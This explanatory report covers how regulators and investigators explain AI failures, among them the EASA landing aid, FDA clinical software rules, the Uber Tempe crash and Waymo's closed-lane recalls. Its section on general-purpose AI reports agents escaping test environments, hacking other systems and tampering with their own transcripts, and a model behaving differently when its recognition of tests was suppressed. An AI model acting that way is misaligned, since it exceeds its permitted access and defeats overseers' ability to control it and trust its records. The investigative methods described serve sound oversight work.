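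If EASA adopted the Luxembourg court's principles anyway, Daedalean could not satisfy the agency by handing over the network's weights or by arguing that the network is too complicated to explain. It would have to show EASA confidential material, even if it kept that material from airlines. These requirements would be useful, but the suggested remedy would transfer less well, because CK needs to know what would have changed one result, whereas a certifier needs to know about landings that nobody has flown. The requirement to explain what the system "actually" did would be the hardest to meet. A credit-scoring company with a points table can meet it by reading the table, but Daedalean would need a method that is faithful for a neural network, and the experiments on saliency maps suggest that it could not simply adopt an existing one.

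### What medical regulators ask of makers

In the United States, a company can avoid the medical-device rules if clinicians can check its software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions without replacing their judgement. Finally, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

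The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current reading of this test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, though the statute is. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, which data it used and what clinical studies found. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA expects this however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. Its examples show where the boundary lies:

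| Software | How the FDA would treat it |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches published guidelines | Not a device |
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Uses the same facts to predict heart trouble in the next 24 hours | A device |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, without showing which variables influenced the advice | A device |
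| Finds abnormalities in a scan | A device, however well it explains itself |

The 24-hour limit reflects the FDA's view that clinicians making urgent decisions have no time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more likely to follow the software uncritically. Lawyers at Covington explain in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 version dealt with urgency under the third criterion, that the new one moves it to the fourth, and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A doctor could check Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model by hand, but perhaps not while deciding whether to admit a patient who is struggling to breathe, so the FDA might well class even this model as a device.

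Much of what the FDA means by the "basis" of a recommendation is evidence about data and testing. The agency also faults the mammogram software for not showing the key variables, which a developer could try to supply with SHAP. It says developers may in some cases need to run usability tests, which would show whether clinicians understood the list of variables but not whether the list was right.

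A black box that fails the fourth criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a device, so its maker has to satisfy the FDA's device rules. Those rules focus on safety and effectiveness and impose no general duty to explain each output. Makers of software that works from patient records can therefore choose between making it reviewable and accepting more oversight, but makers of image readers don't have that choice.

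The FDA may move further towards judging medical devices by their behaviour when they use generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency is considering a test of competence before sale, loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. Comparing these devices to clinicians has the same weakness as comparing a neural network to a trainee pilot, because the people who examine doctors know much more about how doctors fail than about how language models do.

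Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), enforces device regulations from 2002 that contain no specific duty to explain a model's output. In 2024 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles encourage makers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic when that is available, which it is not for most neural networks.

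The MHRA has been looking for something more specific through its AI Airlock programme, in which it works with developers and others on the problems of regulating AI devices. The programme held a workshop on explainability. MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes the main result as a set of recommendations for updating the agency's policy and guidance so that devices have the right level of transparency and explainability. The workshop's findings also go to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which published its own advice in September 2026. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations the following month (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

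The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* highlights continuous monitoring of devices in use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Monitoring can show that a device has become less accurate at a particular hospital without showing why. The tougher powers would help with explanation only if they let the MHRA run a manufacturer's model on cases the agency chooses.

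### Explanations as evidence in a hospital's safety case

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 already requires manufacturers of health software to produce a safety case, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation that deploys the software. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) proposes including the output of explanation methods as part of the evidence in safety cases for medical AI. It demonstrates this with a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator, and concludes that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to establish safety.

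The ventilator model's developers might claim in its safety case that the model relies on clinically important facts. They could support this with a ranking of its inputs and ask intensive-care doctors to review it. If the ranking put the patient's ward above their oxygen level, that would be a possible hazard, and the developers would have to investigate it before anyone used the model.

A sensible-looking ranking of inputs is weak evidence of how a model makes decisions. Slack and colleagues hid a model's real rule from LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP a poor guide to how changing an input affects the output. The developers should therefore test the model directly by changing the oxygen level in a few thousand records, and report in the safety case how often the advice changes. Because the manufacturer writes the safety case, the NHS should choose the explanation method and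 its settings.

### Whether the duty is a fiction

A company can obey rules like these and leave the person no better informed. Górski, drawing partly on his experience of building explanation systems, calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. In research with lawyers, people were unsure what to make of a text in which the passages most important to the model were highlighted. A lender can also give accurate information that does not explain the applicant's own result. It might say that income carries half the weight across all applicants, when this applicant was refused because of a poor credit history. Yet an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court have accepted overall weights as enough. The Court of Justice has since held that the right extends to the result in the person's own case, so overall weights alone would probably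 not be enough now.

A company could also follow the official guidelines on the GDPR without explaining an individual decision. According to Górski, the guidelines say that a company should disclose the categories of data it uses, why those data are relevant, how it builds a profile and how it uses the profile in a decision. Dun & Bradstreet could have disclosed all of this without telling CK why she scored badly.

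His remedy is to ask for a justification instead of a technical explanation. A judge who relies on an expert witness must give reasons for accepting the expert's view, but need not describe the brain activity behind the decision. A bank that refuses credit on the basis of a credit score should likewise set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument for why these justify the refusal.

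This would help an applicant more than a list of SHAP values, because a court can assess the bank's argument and reject it. But a justification need not be the reason for the decision. If a model marked CK down for her address and the bank justified the refusal by her income, the argument could be lawful and persuasive but hide the real cause. That is hard to reconcile with the duty to explain what the company "actually" did. An applicant has good reason to ask for both the cause and the justification, but an air accident investigator needs the cause. It would be dangerous for a safety regulator to accept a justification instead, because "glare on the wet surface" would justify the landing aid's error and leave the fault in place.

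The best reply to those who call the duty to explain a fiction is that it affects which models companies build, even if customers don't understand the letters they receive. Górski himself cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and says this matches his own experience. He also reports that law is one of the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation. Where the law does not require explanations, as with many AI tools for lawyers, at least one survey suggests that effectiveness takes priority.

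If this is right, a duty to explain has some of the same effect as Rudin's ban on unnecessary black boxes, and the FDA's exemption probably has a similar effect on software that works from patient records. But the evidence is thin, and banks have other reasons to prefer simple models, including supervisors' rules on model risk and the convenience of their own staff. The effect also depends on a readable model being available. No such model can find a runway in a photograph, so a strict duty would either keep the landing aid out of aircraft or push Daedalean towards an explanation that only looks adequate.

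### When another company holds the evidence

The phone company that turned CK away could not have explained her score, because Dun & Bradstreet had calculated it. The *SCHUFA* ruling treats an influential score as a decision in its own right, so the duty to explain falls on the company that produced it. Article 86 of the AI Act instead places the duty on the organisation that uses the system. Górski warns that when several companies share in developing and running a system, each may understand only its own part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy.

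Article 13 is meant to help by requiring the developer to pass information on. But the developer writes the instructions before anyone uses the system, whereas the person affected asks about one decision. An employer might learn from the instructions that a hiring program considers experience and qualifications, but not why it ranked a particular applicant forty-first. To explain that ranking, someone must have kept the input and the exact version of the model, and be able to run it again with changes. If the program is built on another company's language model, that version may no longer be available by the time the applicant complains.

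Public bodies are in the same position when they buy systems they do not understand. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, opaque risk-scoring tools contributed to discrimination against families. According to Górski, officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and could not explain them further.

Enforcement agencies have stronger powers than the people who complain to them. Under the AI Act, agencies can obtain a high-risk system's source code in some circumstances. But for a neural network, an inspector would learn far more from the weights and from running the model on her own test cases. She would also need the expertise to recognise an inadequate answer. Despite a final judgment in CK's favour, Vienna's officials accepted an explanation that the court had already found insufficient.

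EASA is better placed than CK was, because it can refuse to approve the landing aid until Daedalean produces the evidence. As a condition of approval, it can also require the company to keep every version of the network and let the agency run it. If EASA leaves these terms out, it may have to ask for the same material after a crash, when the company has the most to lose by providing it.

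## Whether an accident can be explained after it happens

An investigator who obtains everything she asks for may still be able to explain only part of an accident. The easiest part to establish is usually what the system sensed, what it output and what the people did, in order. She may also find the trigger, the condition without which the system would not have failed. The hardest part to explain is why the model responded to that condition as it did.

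Suppose an aircraft runs off the end of a runway after the landing aid placed the threshold fifty metres too far along. The sequence might be that incorrect runway corners appeared late in the approach, the display marked them as valid, and the pilot followed them. The trigger might be a band of tyre marks. The reason might be that people had mislabelled the corners in some training pictures, or that few of those pictures showed tyre marks. Each reason would require a different repair.

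### What a recorder has to keep

EASA's objective EXP-09 requires a developer to provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain a system's behaviour and its interactions with the crew. Recording should start automatically, either before the system starts or at the same time, and continue for as long as the system operates. The airline can use the data to check that it is operating the system safely, and the developer can use them to see whether conditions in service have drifted from those it assumed. Accident investigators need the data to be stored in a crash-protected recorder, which the other two uses don't require.

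Investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. They should also be able to tell when communication between the system and the crew failed, which may require voice recordings or images of what the crew did. An airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash and keeps its contents for long periods without power. The developer also has to supply ways to find the memory and tools to make its contents readable.

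A record of inputs and outputs is useful because the landing network's weights are frozen, so anyone with those weights and the recorded picture can run the network again and recover every intermediate value. But the picture has to be exact. At one byte per colour value, a frame takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so ten frames a second over a three-minute approach would fill about 1.4 gigabytes. Ordinary video compression would save most of that space, but it slightly alters the pixels. The network might not repeat its mistake on the altered picture, even if a person would see the same runway.

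On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. The regulation requires manufacturers to fit a data storage system for automated driving and to monitor and report performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

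Earlier UN regulations cover two kinds of recorder, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. Event data recorders, under Regulations 160 and 169, record how a vehicle moved around the time of a crash. The data storage system under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, mainly shows whether the driver or the automation was in control. Neither would reveal much about why software misread a scene.

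Camera images would help more. While the new regulation was in draft, the working group on recorders agreed to make these images mandatory. A proposed amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, set the recording period at seven seconds before and after a triggering event. Delegates changed the data-recording specifications again in the final version.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

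| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
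| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels were dangerous because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It could not work out a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It was not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

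The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that a false alarm would not cause a violent stop and the operator could take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 miles an hour.

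A rough calculation from the log suggests that the car could still have stopped in time 2.6 seconds before impact, even with the woman wrongly labelled as a bicycle, if the software had used her earlier positions to predict that she would keep crossing. The car was then travelling at 19.9 metres per second and was about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Ignoring any processing delay, the car would have covered about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, or 42 in all. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, too few to stop in.

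The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had logged no interaction, and phone records showed a video streaming throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. A recorder that kept only the last seven seconds would have captured every label in the table but missed most of this pattern of distraction.

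The contributing factors in the crash included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross where she did, and weak state oversight. The NTSB also faulted Uber for switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it. Investigators established all this without finding out why the software mislabelled the pedestrian.

The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software misclassified her, and they don't quite agree. According to the factual section of its report, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. According to the analysis section, the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk, and it misclassified her because identifying objects is hard for any such system. The second account fits the described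 design better, but it would apply to almost any mistake. It doesn't establish whether the bicycle at her side caused the error or whether the training data contained too few people like her.

Uber made the car safer anyway by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake at once in an emergency. This is good evidence for the view that regulators can often manage without an explanation of the network, since the changes make a wrong label less harmful whatever caused it. Such changes would help much less where the label itself determines what the car should do, as with a stop sign.

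### What a replay can establish

Uber also simulated the crash using software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is evidence that the repair worked, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation could not show why the March version had failed. To find out, an investigator would need to run the March version on the recorded sensor data, confirm that its labels changed as they did before the crash, and then change one thing in the data at a time, for example by removing the bicycle.

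Even an exact copy of the software and data may not be enough to reproduce a failure. Uber's software gave priority to more recent detections, so a replay that delivered the radar and lidar readings in a slightly different order might produce different labels. The recorder therefore has to save when each reading arrived as well as the reading itself.

The landing aid is easier to replay because its network processes one picture at a time. If the recorded picture produces the same wrong corners on an identical processor, a temporary hardware fault probably wasn't the cause. The investigator can then edit the picture. If painting out the tyre marks moves the predicted threshold back by 45 of the 50 metres, while removing the glare moves it by 2, the tyre marks are very probably the trigger. Examining the network's internal computation might also identify which neurons respond to the marks.

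None of this shows how training produced that response. The investigator would have to check the training pictures, and might find that 300 of the 2,000 showing heavy tyre marks have corners labelled in the wrong place. To test whether those labels caused the failure, the developers could retrain the network several times with corrected labels and several times with the original ones. They need several runs of each because networks trained on identical data can behave differently. If only the networks trained on corrected labels place the threshold properly, the labels were at fault. Replaying the same input on the same model is therefore usually enough to confirm a failure and, with careful edits, to find its trigger, but explaining why the model responded that way may require training records, which aircraft don't carry.

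### Waymo's closed lanes

By Waymo's own analysis, its driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 such cases. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

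Waymo said its cars entered the roadworks in May because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. These two failures need different fixes. Waymo would have to improve perception if a car did not recognise the closure, but change the software's priorities if the car recognised it and entered anyway, perhaps to avoid debris. Waymo presumably had the recordings and software for every car, yet it did not identify in its report which failure occurred in which car.

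Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In early November a Waymo car also tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The closed-lane incidents may have had new causes, so they don't prove that Waymo misunderstood the earlier ones. But they do show that even after a broad repair, a company needs to know which situations its software still gets wrong.

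California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other cities too. It announced two recalls on 20 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). For closed lanes, the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

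The department is asking for better behaviour without requiring an explanation of the network. That is reasonable, and removing freeways from the operational design domain protects road workers in the meantime. But improvement is harder to prove without a known cause. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 300 closures without an entry to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they enter fewer than 1 in 100. Those closures would also have to resemble the ones the cars will meet later. If Waymo knew that a particular arrangement of cones or competing hazard caused the entries, it could test hundreds of variations directly.

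### Incidents with general-purpose AI

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report in December. An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools. An agent's transcript records much of what happened, but an investigator should check it against the logs of the computers the agent reached, because a model's written account of its actions can be wrong or incomplete. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

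An investigator can reproduce a language model's internal states during an incident by feeding the recorded transcript back through the model. The activations at each word depend only on the model's weights and the text up to that point, so they match the originals apart from rounding. She has to use the recorded text because a new run from the same starting point would probably diverge within a few sentences. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. She also needs the exact version of the model and its complete input, including the developer's instructions and everything the tools returned.

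With those activations, she can examine the moments before the harmful action using probes or tools that turn activations into text. That text can be false, so if it suggests that the model mistook the real computers for part of an exercise, she would still need to test that explanation.

One test is to restart the model many times from just before the action, with one detail changed. Suppose it breaks out in 30 of 200 runs with its original instructions, but in only 4 of 200 when the investigator removes the instruction to finish the task at any cost. That instruction evidently contributed. This method may find nothing if the action is very rare. An action that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000.

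Investigators also have to do the reruns in a sealed copy of the original surroundings, which may look more like a test than the original did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changed when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests, so a harmless rerun doesn't show that the original incident was a fluke. Finding the trigger also doesn't establish why the model acted as it did. The reason matters because a model that mistook a real system for an exercise needs a different correction from one that recognised the system as real and carried on.

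### When the company explains its own accident

The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from a playback that Uber supplied. Investigators compared the playback's record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's control modules and found the two consistent. The Volvo modules had not recorded how Uber's software classified anything, so the only evidence of those classifications is Uber's data. There is little reason to doubt them, since they reflect badly on Uber, but investigators would have had more reason to be suspicious of data that cleared the company.

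The same investigation shows how an outsider can check a company's claim. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and concluded that its automatic braking, had it been on, would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The result was flattering to Volvo, which had assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, then drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

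The purpose of an inquiry affects what a company has reason to disclose. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The official inquiries into AI companies are closer to enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

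By then, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

Regulators can use a subpoena or formal investigation to obtain documents that a company would rather not share voluntarily. But a company that expects a penalty has good reason to answer narrowly, and officials can't tell from documents alone whether the company has found the right cause. Waymo's spokesperson called its freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the California regulator saw them as a recurring hazard. Both descriptions can fit the same events if nobody has established what the events have in common.

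Replays are stronger evidence when the investigator chooses them. If Daedalean chose them, it could remove the glare from the accident picture, truthfully report that the threshold moved by only 2 metres, and never test the effect of the tyre marks. The landing network is small enough for the company to hand its weights to an outside laboratory. Language-model companies guard their weights much more closely, so investigators would probably have to run their tests on the company's own computers. They would then need a way to confirm that the model there is the one involved in the incident.
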